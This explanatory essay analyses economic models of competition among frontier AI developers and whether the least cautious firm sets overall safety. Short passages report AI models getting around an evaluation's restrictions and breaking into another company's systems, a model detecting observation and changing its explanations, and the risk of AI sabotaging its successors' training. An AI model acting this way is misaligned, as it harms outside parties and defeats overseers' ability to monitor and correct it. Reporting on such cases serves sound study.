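# Whether the least cautious firm sets the level of safety investment among competing AI developers

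## What the claim says and how firms' precautions combine into one risk

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and some of their leaders have publicly warned that such systems could escape human control. Each company decides how much to give up for safety. It can test a model for longer before release, restrict what the model will do for users, or use computing power to study the model instead of making it more capable. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power, time and capability that a developer gives up for safety.

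People who worry about competition among AI developers often say that the least cautious firm decides how safe the whole field is. This is the firm that accepts the most risk for a given gain in competitive position. Its leaders may care less about the harm, believe the danger is small, or run a company that has fallen behind and has less to lose.

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, includes a version of the claim. Anthropic had earlier committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but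 added that this had not happened yet. The passage remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

The claim combines three ideas. The first is that overall risk depends only on the least safe firm, so extra care by any other firm changes nothing. The second is that firms that see a rival taking fewer precautions reduce their own to match. The third is that the least safe firm tends to win because precautions reduce performance, so the world ends up relying on the system whose makers took the least care.

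None of these claims implies the others. If every cautious firm keeps its standards out of conviction, no firm is matching another, but a single reckless rival could still cause the disaster. If all firms loosen their standards in step but each runs its own separate risk of an accident, the behaviour claim is true and the outcome claim is false, since every firm adds to the total risk. Corner-cutting could also win races in a field where no firm ever reacts to another. Anthropic's passage includes elements of all three claims. Anthropic says that risk depends on many developers, that the laxest would pull ahead, and that it will therefore not promise to follow its own industry-wide recommendations alone.

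If the outcome claim holds, restraint by one company achieves little, and only a limit on every company would work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a legal limit of this kind at the end of November 2026, according to an Axios article that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, replied that such rules amount to regulatory capture, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and small firms cannot. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe took a milder view in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the safety views are sincere, but also that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A company that profits from the claim may still be right, so the claim needs to be checked on its merits.

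### What a firm gives up and what it can win

A firm that makes its system safer usually loses some competitive performance, and the size of this loss is the safety-performance tradeoff. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) treat it as an example of a "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying a system that respects human values instead of an equally capable one that does not. The tax can be small when safety is part of what the firm sells. Jensen and colleagues point out, for example, that few people would buy a self-driving car that performs well but crashes.

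How much a performance lead improves a firm's chance of winning depends on the contest. In the simplest formula economists use, which Jensen and colleagues adopt, a firm's chance equals its own performance divided by the sum of everyone's. A firm with a performance of 12 against two rivals with 10 each wins 12/32 of the time, or 37.5%. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, raises each firm's performance to a power α before dividing. At α = 6 the same lead wins about 60% of the time, and at α = 30 it wins 99%. α measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises a firm's chance of winning (or its share of the prize, if several firms divide it).

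The winner collects a prize that the losers do not, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) stresses that a catastrophe falls on winner and loser alike. This makes safety a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who provides it. A developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, makes this point about dangerous capabilities and the theft of models. Public goods invite free riding because each party would like the others to provide them.

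### The smallest, the summed and the largest contribution

How bad the free riding gets depends on how separate contributions combine. For a long time economists summed them. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each member forges one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, as when many people try for a single prize of overwhelming importance and one success is enough for all.

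Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with city walls. The defence may depend on the total strength of one wall, the height of the wall at its lowest point, or the height of the tallest of several walls. He then works out how much effort each person will choose in a Nash equilibrium, where everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's. A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others have chosen, so no player in an equilibrium can gain by changing alone. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players.

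Take two people who keep a computer system running. Left alone, the first would find 3 units of effort worthwhile and the second 5.

Under the weakest-link rule, the first person does best by matching the second's effort up to 3, and the second does best by matching the first's up to 5. Every equal pair from (0, 0) to (3, 3) is therefore an equilibrium. Varian considers (3, 3) the likely outcome because both people prefer it to the others, and it is the only equilibrium if they move one after the other. At (3, 3), the person who gains least from reliability relative to the cost of effort sets the level of reliability for both.

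If the efforts add up instead, and the first person wants a total of 3 while the second wants a total of 5, the second supplies all 5 and the first supplies nothing. The more careful person now sets the level instead of the less careful one, even though only the rule for combining efforts has changed.

Under the weakest-link rule, the careful person stops at 3 because the other person's 3 caps the result, so further effort would be wasted. A careful AI firm might cut its safety investment for this reason alone, even if it were not racing and had no fear of losing customers.

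Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about the weakest-link rule. Whoever cuts a unit of effort from the smallest contribution loses a full unit of the public good, so there is little room to free ride. He found the shortfall much milder than under the sum rule, and worst under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory by having subjects contribute in sequence under all three rules, and found the pattern the theory predicts. But in these models nobody gains by doing better than others. When restraint also makes a player lose its place in a contest, as in Polborn's model, much of the reason for optimism disappears.

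### Three rules for disaster

For AI, the effective level of safety is the chance that no disaster happens. Most published models use one of three rules to get from each firm's own chance of causing a disaster to the chance that any disaster happens. In these rules, *r* is a firm's risk of causing a disaster and *q* is its chance of winning.

- Weakest-link rule: overall risk equals the highest *r* in the field.
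- Independent-risk rule: each firm adds its own separate chance of disaster. Multiply together every firm's chance of staying safe, (1 − *r*), and subtract the product from 1.
- Winner-only rule: only the firm that wins can cause a disaster. Overall risk is the average of the firms' risks, weighted by *q*.

Polborn uses the weakest-link rule, while Jensen and colleagues compare the other two.

The weakest-link and independent-risk rules are more similar than they look, differing in how they assume the firms' risks are related. The weakest-link rule assumes that whenever the safest firm would cause a disaster, the riskiest firm would too. Under the independent-risk rule, whether one firm causes a disaster has no bearing on whether another does. Real firms may well fall between these cases, sharing some blind spots but not others.

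The independent-risk rule is also a form of Hirshleifer's sum when risk is measured as a hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses this measure, in which hazard adds up over time and a total hazard of *H* corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). Independent hazards add up across firms in the same way. The winner-only rule matches none of Hirshleifer's three rules, because only one firm's safety level counts, chosen as if by lottery.

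### Three firms

Suppose firm A carries a 1% risk of causing a disaster, firm B 2% and firm C 10%. The weakest-link rule puts the overall risk at 10%. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three firms stay safe is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.873, so the overall risk is 12.7%. If only the winner's risk counts and each firm wins a third of the time, the overall risk is 4.3%. If C wins 60% of the time and the others 20% each, it is 6.6%.

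The table gives the overall risk after one firm halves its own.

| Rule | No change | A halves (to 0.5%) | B halves (to 1%) | C halves (to 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Independent risks | 12.7% | 12.2% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Winner-only, equal chances | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Winner-only, C wins 60% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 3.6% |

Taken literally, the outcome claim is true only in the top row, where A and B achieve nothing by being more careful. A weaker version holds in all four rows, because halving C's risk lowers the total by far the most. Someone who could influence only one firm would therefore pick C whichever rule applies.

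The weaker version also has limits. If all three firms have a risk of 10%, the total is 10% under the weakest-link and winner-only rules, but 27.1% under independent risks. When firms are about equally dangerous, no single firm sets the level, and the number of firms matters a great deal. Now suppose, with the earlier risks, that C is so far behind that it wins only 2% of the time, while A and B each win 49% of the time. The winner-only total drops to about 1.7%, and halving B's risk now reduces it more than halving C's. Whether a reckless firm that is far behind matters therefore depends mostly on the rule, since its risk counts in full if it can cause a disaster without winning, but hardly at all if it has to win first.

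The table also holds each firm's chance of winning fixed, which the safety-performance tradeoff makes doubtful. In the case where C wins 60% of the time, suppose B halves its risk from 2% to 1%, but the effort also halves its chance of winning, and C gains what B loses. The overall risk then rises from 6.6% to 7.3%, even though B has become safer. This is an example of the selection claim, and it doesn't require any firm to copy another.

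The effect is stronger when the race is more decisive, meaning that α is higher. If C, the riskiest firm, leads its two rivals in performance by 20%, the winner-only total is 4.7% at α = 1 and 6.6% at α = 6. As α grows further, the total approaches 10%, which is the figure under the weakest-link rule. If the safest firm leads instead, the total falls towards 1% as α grows.

### Which dangers follow which rule

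The weakest-link rule fits a danger with one unknown threshold that all developers share. Polborn's example comes from 1942, when physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The answer depended on physics, which was the same for an American bomb as for a German one. The AI counterpart would be a level of capability or autonomy beyond which people lose control of a system, whoever built it. If such a threshold exists, the firm that goes furthest determines whether it is crossed, and the other firms' restraint does not reduce the risk. It is uncertain how closely AI resembles this case. Developers who train similar systems by similar methods may well share a threshold. If their designs and safeguards differ enough, each firm has its own threshold, and the risks become partly independent.

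Accidents inside one company fit the independent-risk rule better. In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Extra care at Anthropic or Google could not have prevented that, and a lapse at either company would have added to the total risk. Anthropic's policy lists the related danger that AI systems a company relies on heavily could sabotage its work, for example by manipulating how their successors are trained. Much of that risk depends on each company's own monitoring and code review.

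Misuse looks like a weakest-link problem. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that gives significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only a basic technical education. If one company's safeguards turn away someone seeking such help, that person can try another company. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, makes the general point that even perfect mitigation at OpenAI might not stop others from deploying dangerous capabilities. A lax developer adds to this risk only if its model is capable enough to help.

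The capability gap, meaning the difference in performance between the leading developer and the next one, therefore matters for misuse. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can alter it in ways that leave few guardrails. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. If the gap is similar for dangerous skills, safeguards that only the leading companies apply limit misuse for about that long.

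The winner-only rule applies only if a single system becomes dominant. The most likely route is AI that does AI research. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for this, which is met by models that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or by a doubling in the pace of progress that automation plausibly explains. A developer that got there first might pull so far ahead that only its own precautions mattered. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists reasons to doubt this. Several developers might get there at nearly the same time, or rivals might catch up through espionage or independent discovery. The rule also leaves out anything the losers' systems do before the race ends. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test, when no developer was close to winning.

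In practice, competing AI developers face all of these dangers at once. An extra month of testing at a cautious firm can reduce the risk of that firm's own accidents without reducing the risk from a shared threshold.

### Why spending is a poor measure of safety

All three rules require knowing each firm's risk, which outsiders don't. The obvious substitute, safety spending, leaves out some of the largest sacrifices firms make for safety. According to Ya Libnan, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. A delay like that may cost more than a year of safety salaries.

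*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending on safety research reduces the hazard. Two firms with equal safety budgets could therefore have risks as different as A's 1% and C's 10%.

A firm can spend more on safety and still become less safe. Jensen and colleagues express a firm's safety as its odds of avoiding a disaster, so a 2% risk means odds of 49 to 1. In their formula, these odds grow with the computing power that the firm devotes to safety and shrink as its system becomes more capable. Suppose the odds rise with the square root of safety computing and are inversely proportional to performance. If a firm with a 2% risk doubles its safety computing while its performance triples, its odds fall from 49 to about 23, and its risk rises to 4.1%.

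In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about rival states rather than firms, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that making a technology safer can also raise total risk, because competitors respond by deploying more dangerous versions of it. They call this risk compensation. In their model, it stops once the technology is safe enough, and further improvements then lower total risk.

Direct tests of models get closer to what matters, but they can show a model improving in one respect and getting worse in another. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on an internal computer-use benchmark, 3.4% of outcomes were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model sometimes detected that it was being observed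 and changed its explanations accordingly.

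## Why a cautious firm may loosen its limits to match a reckless rival

In April 2025, Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, presented a model in which a firm that is stricter than its rivals falls behind in the race and gains no extra safety. Even a firm that fears disaster has a reason, in the model, to take more risk when a rival does.

In the model, each firm chooses x, which measures how loosely it restrains its version of a new technology. For AI, x is how much a system may do on its own. Disaster strikes if any firm's x exceeds a critical level, which is unknown but the same for every firm, so the weakest-link rule applies. The firms share the same estimate, F(x), of the probability that a given x exceeds that level. The overall risk is F(x_max), where x_max is the highest x that any firm chooses.

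If there is no disaster, firm i wins with probability q_i, which is x_i^α divided by the sum of all the firms' x_j^α. Here α is decisiveness, as before. Winning is worth π_i to firm i, losing is worth 0, and a disaster costs every firm 1. The firm's expected payoff is therefore

U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] · q_i · π_i − F(x_max)

The prize value π measures how much disaster risk a firm will accept for a better chance of winning. A firm with π = 0.1 would accept one additional percentage point of disaster risk for every ten points added to its chance of winning. A firm with π = 0 would accept no added risk. Polborn illustrates this case with the physicist Arthur Compton, who wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind. A firm with π = 1 would be indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between the prize and disaster. The most reckless firm is the one with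 the highest π. All the firms hold the same view of the danger, so it differs from the others only in how much it values winning.

### Why all the firms end up equally loose

Suppose two firms compete at α = 3 and that risk rises in proportion to looseness. Firm A picks a level of looseness that carries a 2% risk, and firm B picks one that carries 5%. The overall risk is 5%, and A wins only 6% of the time. If A loosens to B's level, its chance of winning rises by 44 percentage points to 50%, while the overall risk stays at 5%.

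The same argument applies to any firm below the top. Its own x affects its chance of winning but not F(x_max), so its payoff rises as it loosens, however little it values the prize. All the firms must therefore be equally loose in any equilibrium, at least when each firm picks one definite level instead of choosing at random.

Some AI developers reason in much the same way. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, certain frontier safety frameworks let a company lower its safeguards once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that this would not add much to the total risk, though GovAI discusses ways in which it could. In Polborn's model this reasoning is exactly right, but only because the firms share one critical level.

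### Why only the most reckless firm's values count

Suppose all the firms set their limits at the same level. None of them wants to tighten, for the reason just given, but one might want to loosen further than the rest. The benefit to that firm would be π times the increase in its chance of surviving and winning, and the harm would be the increase in the probability of disaster.

That increase in disaster risk harms every firm equally, whereas the gain is proportional to π. So if the firm with the highest π wouldn't benefit overall from going further, no firm would. Whether a common level is an equilibrium therefore depends on the highest π and the number of firms, not on the other firms' values of π.

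The effect can be large. When two cautious firms, each with π = 0.01, compete in a very decisive race (α = 30), the risk of disaster in the safest equilibrium is 6.9%. If a firm with π = 0.1 replaces one of them, that risk rises to 41.7%, and the remaining cautious firm loosens its limits to that level too.

At 41.7%, matching its reckless rival raises the cautious firm's payoff by only about 0.003, on a scale where a disaster lowers the payoff by 1. If the cautious firm had kept to the 6.9% level, it would almost certainly have lost the race, but it didn't value the race much.

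The reckless firm wants to be ahead, but it doesn't want to be at 41.7% either. Polborn does not work through the case where the cautious firm keeps its limits, but the result can be calculated from his payoff function. If the cautious firm could bind itself to the 6.9% level, the reckless firm would do best at about 7.8%, which is enough to win 97% of the time. The overall risk would be 7.8% instead of 41.7%, and both firms would be better off.

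Without a binding promise, the firms can't sustain this arrangement. Once the reckless firm is at 7.8%, the cautious one can loosen its limits to match at no added risk. The reckless firm then loosens a little more to regain its lead, and the cautious one follows again, though it never wanted to race. This race to the bottom continues until both reach 41.7%, where another small lead is no longer worth the extra danger to the reckless firm.

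*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that commitment can help. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that if one firm can convince its rivals that it will move cautiously, they should slow down as well.

Maximal recklessness is also always an equilibrium in this model, whatever the firms value. If every other firm has removed all restraint, a firm that tightens alone loses the race and leaves the risk unchanged. In the example with one reckless firm, every common level from 41.7% upwards is also an equilibrium.

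Following Hirshleifer, Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium. The firms would settle on it for the same reasons as the two people in Varian's example. Coordination experiments can test whether real groups do this. If groups don't settle on the safest equilibrium, the percentages given here are too low.

### How decisiveness raises the risk

The trade-off is easier to see after adding 1 to the payoff, which then becomes [1 − F(x_max)] × (1 + πq). This is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of surviving. Polborn defines the survival elasticity as the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when a firm at the top loosens by 1%. If that loosening lowers the chance from 0.600 to 0.588, a fall of 2%, the elasticity is 2.

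The same 1% loosening raises the value of surviving by απq(1 − q)/(1 + πq) percent. If this is more than the survival elasticity, the firm loosens further. With N equal competitors, q is 1/N, so a common level can be an equilibrium only if

survival elasticity ≥ απ(N − 1)/N² ÷ (1 + π/N)

where π belongs to the most reckless firm. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the survival elasticity is simply p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of disaster.

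For two firms with π = 0.1 and α = 3, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.25 ÷ 1.05 = 0.071. Setting p/(1 − p) equal to this gives p = 6.7%. At α = 30, the right-hand side is ten times larger, and p is 41.7%.

The firms accept a 42% chance of disaster in a race for a prize that each values at a tenth of the loss from a disaster. Suppose both are at a level with a 10% risk, and one loosens its limits by 1%. The risk rises to 10.1%, but at α = 30 the firm's chance of winning rises from 50% to 57%, so loosening is worthwhile. The other firm then matches it, leaving them level again at a slightly higher risk. This repeats until the risk reaches 42%, when loosening by another 1% is no longer worthwhile.

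The extra risk gains the firms nothing, because two firms with equal limits each win half the time, whether those limits are loose or strict. If they could choose jointly, they would pick zero risk and each have an expected payoff of 0.05, compared with −0.39 when they compete at α = 30. A firm with no rival would also choose zero risk, since it would win anyway.

If α is high enough, maximal recklessness is the only equilibrium. Suppose there are two firms, π = 0.1, and a complete lack of restraint would carry a 50% risk. The threshold for α is then 42. Lowering the prize to π = 0.01 raises the threshold to 402, but above it maximal recklessness is still the only equilibrium.

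It is unclear how decisive a race for advanced AI would be. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, suggests that this depends on how researchers make progress. If they mainly run known methods on more computing power, whoever is ahead now is likely to stay ahead, and the race is decisive. If they don't know which algorithms will work, luck matters more and a small lead helps less.

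In Emery and colleagues' main model, only the winner can cause a disaster, yet decisiveness still makes the race more dangerous. When no firm knows its rival's capability, they prove that risk rises with decisiveness except where the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply and then falls slightly at very high decisiveness. The link between decisiveness and danger therefore doesn't depend on a shared threshold, although exact matching does.

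### Why two firms are worse than ten

Polborn finds that risk falls as the number of competitors grows, even though each has a smaller stake in what happens to the group. At α = 30, his formula gives a risk of 42% for two firms and 21% for ten.

A small lead adds less to a firm's chance of winning when it has more rivals. With two firms, loosening its limits by 1% raises a firm's chance from 50% to 57%. With ten, it raises it from 10% to 13%. Polborn writes that "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die," so adding firms doesn't dilute the harm each one suffers from a disaster the way it would dilute the harm from ordinary pollution.

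A smaller effect works in the other direction. A firm with nine rivals expects to win less, so it has slightly less to lose in a disaster. Polborn shows that this effect cannot reverse the result if π is at most 1.

The figure of 21% is too low, however, because the formula only ensures that no firm gains from loosening its limits slightly beyond the common level. A firm might still gain from loosening them a lot. With ten firms at α = 30, a firm that loosens by 10% raises its chance of winning from 10% to 66%. If the common risk is 21%, this adds only about two percentage points of danger, so the firm would loosen, and 21% isn't an equilibrium. Polborn presents the formula only as a necessary condition and also gives the full condition, which covers steps of every size. The table compares the two for π = 0.1. The figures for the full condition come from a new numerical calculation, not from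 his paper.

| Number of firms | α = 3, small steps only | α = 3, all steps | α = 30, small steps only | α = 30, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Two firms are still the worst case, but in the very decisive race, adding competitors helps much less than the formula suggests. The benefit of adding competitors is also doubtful outside the model, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms make the race riskier.

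### When loosening costs something

A firm in this model pays nothing to loosen or tighten its limits, which is more realistic for some decisions than for others. Letting an AI system act without a person's approval may need little more than a change of settings, but training a larger system costs a great deal of money.

Polborn considers what happens when x is a costly activity, such as investment in the dangerous technology. Firms that value winning about equally still choose the same level of x. A firm that values winning much less may now choose a lower level, because matching its rivals would cost money even though it would add no risk. If the activity is expensive enough, a very decisive race no longer forces every firm to be maximally reckless.

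In the earlier example, the cautious firm gained only 0.003 by matching its reckless rival at 41.7%. It would not match if it expected more harm than that from loosening its limits, through lost customers, lawsuits or departing staff. Firms that care almost as much about winning as the most reckless one would need a stronger reason not to match.

Unlike building a larger system, shortening tests saves a firm money, because testing uses staff time and computing power. It also helps the firm gain on its rivals. A cautious firm may therefore resist building a larger system but still spend less time testing the one it has.

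### When firms can see each other stop

The firms in Polborn's basic model choose once and simultaneously, but real developers can watch one another and adjust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) keeps the shared threshold but lets two identical firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. In this model, only the leader's technology creates risk, and the risk ends when both firms have stopped.

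If each firm sees immediately when the other stops loosening its limits, neither will go past the level at which it would stop if it believed its rival would stay where it was. Once both firms reach that level, either can stop safely, because the other will no longer find it worthwhile to continue alone and will stop too. Each firm can work this out in advance, so neither goes further.

Racing forever is therefore not an equilibrium in this model unless the gain from pulling ahead always outweighs the danger. When one firm stops, its rival sees this and responds, whereas in Polborn's model a firm that tightens its limits alone changes nothing because the others have already chosen.

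The firms also no longer always match exactly. Fudenberg and Koh show that they either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different levels below it. A firm might stop early because its rival then has less to gain from continuing and will stop sooner too. A more decisive contest still raises the ceiling, but in one of their examples, the firms stop together when the contest is moderately decisive and at different levels when it is very decisive.

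The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that a firm that stops can never restart, but an AI developer that pauses usually can. If its rival has since gone further without a disaster, the paused firm could catch up without any danger from the shared threshold, and would again be in the position of the cautious firm in Polborn's model. The model with permanent stopping also treats the two firms as identical, so it can't show whether the less cautious of two different firms would determine where both stop.

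### When each firm runs its own risk

A cautious firm can catch up without adding risk because the firms share a threshold. Many dangers from AI, such as accidents inside one company, have no shared threshold. The rest of this analysis is an original, unpublished calculation for two firms. It keeps Polborn's payoffs and his formula for winning but replaces the shared threshold with the independent-risk rule.

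Let f(x) be a firm's own probability of causing a disaster at looseness x. A firm that is neither at zero nor at its maximum looseness does best where

x f′(x)/(1 − f(x)) = απq(1 − q)/(1 + πq)

The left-hand side is the percentage by which a 1% loosening reduces the firm's own chance of staying safe. The right-hand side is the percentage by which the same loosening raises the value of surviving. The rival's choice affects this balance only through q, the firm's chance of winning. In Polborn's model, the same balance applies to a firm at the top. For a firm below the top, the left-hand side is zero because loosening adds no risk, so the firm keeps loosening until it reaches the top.

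When risks are independent, loosening adds danger whatever a firm's position, so the firms no longer match exactly unless they have the same values. If two firms chose the same x, each would win half the time and their left-hand sides would be equal. But their right-hand sides would differ if their π's differed, so at least one firm would want to change its x.

A firm's reaction depends mostly on the term q(1 − q), which is largest when the race is close and shrinks towards zero when one firm is far ahead. A firm that is well behind gains little from loosening slightly, since it will probably lose anyway. When its rival loosens, the firm falls further behind and gains even less from loosening, so it tightens. A firm that is comfortably ahead loosens when its rival closes in. For π = 0.1, a firm switches between these reactions when its chance of winning is about 49%.

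The table shows the best choice for a firm with π = 0.1 as its rival becomes looser, assuming that risk rises in proportion to looseness and that α = 1.

| Rival's risk | Firm's best choice, shared threshold | Firm's best choice, independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 6% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| 8% | 8.0% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 0% |

The two rules lead to the same behaviour as long as the firm is looser than its rival. Once the rival is looser, a firm under the shared threshold matches its rival's risk, however high. If the risks are independent, the firm instead takes less risk as its rival takes more, and it drops out of the race when the rival's risk reaches 10%.

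Each firm's choice depends on the other's, so the equilibrium has to account for both. Two firms with π = 0.1 each settle at a risk of 2.3% under both the shared-threshold and independent-risk rules. If one of them has π = 0.4 instead, both rise to 7.7% under the shared threshold. With independent risks, the reckless firm rises to 5.4%, and the cautious firm responds by becoming safer, dropping to 1.8%.

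The total risk still rises, from 4.6% to 7.1% if the firms' risks are independent, because the cautious firm's extra care offsets only a small part of the risk its rival adds. So a reckless firm can greatly reduce overall safety even if no other firm lowers its standards.

A firm's ability to give up also limits how much risk it will accept. With a shared threshold, giving up doesn't protect a firm from its rival's recklessness, so two firms with π = 0.1 can end up at 42%. With independent risks, giving up removes the firm's own share of the danger, and a firm with an even chance of winning would rather give up than run a risk of its own above 4.8%.

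In the example with two equal firms, this limit binds once α exceeds 2.1. Above that value, no pair of definite choices is stable if the firms can loosen far enough. When both compete hard, at least one would rather drop out, but once it does, the other can relax, which makes competing attractive to the first firm again. *A Game of Competition for Risk* (2023) reaches a similar result in a contest meant to describe firms, banks and insurers, where the only equilibrium has the players choosing their risk at random. In a very decisive AI race with independent risks, a cautious firm might therefore behave erratically, sometimes competing hard and sometimes holding back.

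A firm exposed to both the danger from a shared threshold and the risk of its own accidents would have mixed incentives. Loosening its limits without becoming laxer than its rival would add nothing to the shared danger, but it would raise the firm's own risk of accidents. How far the firm loosened its limits would depend on which danger was larger and whether it could loosen the limit on one without loosening the limit on the other.

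Jensen and colleagues, who use independent risks as their base case, also find that cautious firms don't simply match a rival's lower safety. When two firms in their model differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, the one that fears it more gives up less safety to stay competitive. Their results fit less well with the idea that a firm that falls behind will tighten its limits. Firms in the model also buy computing power, and some turn it into performance more efficiently. When safety reduces performance only slightly, giving the more efficient firm cheaper computing power widens the gap between them, and the weaker firm reduces safety to keep up.

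## How the gap between leader and follower sets safety in a race with one winner

The firms in Polborn's model start from equal positions, and any of them can cause the disaster. Real developers start from different positions, and a firm with a head start can give up some of its lead to take precautions and still win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with such a head start.

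Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety reduces performance, so a team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins by building the first powerful AI. Under the winner-only rule, the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

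A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, a measure of how bad a rival's success is for the team. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a team finds a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster. Teams with higher enmity accept more risk to win, so the least cautious team is the one with the highest *e*.

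### How much safety a lead buys

Bova and colleagues interpret capability as how quickly a team could develop the technology if it took no precautions, so a lead can be measured in months. Suppose total safety takes ten months of extra work, the follower is one month behind the leader, and *e* = 0.5 for both. The gap between them, Δ, is then 0.1. Each team knows the other's capability.

If the leader spends three months on safety, *s* is 0.3. The follower can overtake it by spending just under two months, for a payoff of almost 0.2. Letting the leader win would give the follower only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it cuts its precautions and wins.

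If the leader spends only two months, the follower has to spend less than one month to win, and its payoff from winning is just under 0.1. Losing now gives it 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it has no reason to cut further. The leader therefore stops at two months and wins, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

The same reasoning works for any gap. To win, the follower needs a safety level below *s* − Δ. It would rather lose if *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader takes as much safety as it can without provoking the follower:

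*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is at least *e*

If the follower is three months behind instead of one, the leader can spend six months on safety, and the risk drops to 40%. With a lead of five months or more, the leader can eliminate the risk. If the two teams are equal, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

### Which rival sets the limit

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity but note that it could differ. They don't work out that case, but their reasoning extends to it easily. A rival that trails the leader by Δ and has enmity *e* keeps the leader's safety at or below Δ/*e*. With several rivals, the lowest of these limits applies.

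Suppose a fairly cautious rival with *e* = 0.25 is one month behind the leader, and a reckless one with *e* = 1 is five months behind. The cautious rival limits the leader's safety to 0.4, while the reckless one alone would limit it to 0.5. The leader therefore settles at 0.4, and the reckless firm has no effect unless it is less than four months behind. At two months behind, it would limit the leader's safety to 0.2.

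The formula doesn't include the leader's own enmity. A leader that badly wants to win still chooses as much safety as its lead allows, because cutting safety further would gain it nothing. A leader that saw little danger would have less reason to use its lead for safety. In Polborn's model, by contrast, the firm that most values winning sets the safety level for everyone.

Armstrong assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees a win and that only the winner can cause harm. Emery and colleagues call both assumptions extreme. A firm's recklessness matters even when it is five months behind if it can still win through luck or cause a disaster without winning.

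### What happens when teams know more

To calculate the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means capability matters much more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. They then compare three situations for *n* teams.

- No team knows any team's capability, including its own. All choose *s* = μ/(*en*), and the risk is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*.
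- Each team knows only its own capability, *x*. It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The risk is 1 − μ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/[(*n* + 1)μ^*n*] otherwise.
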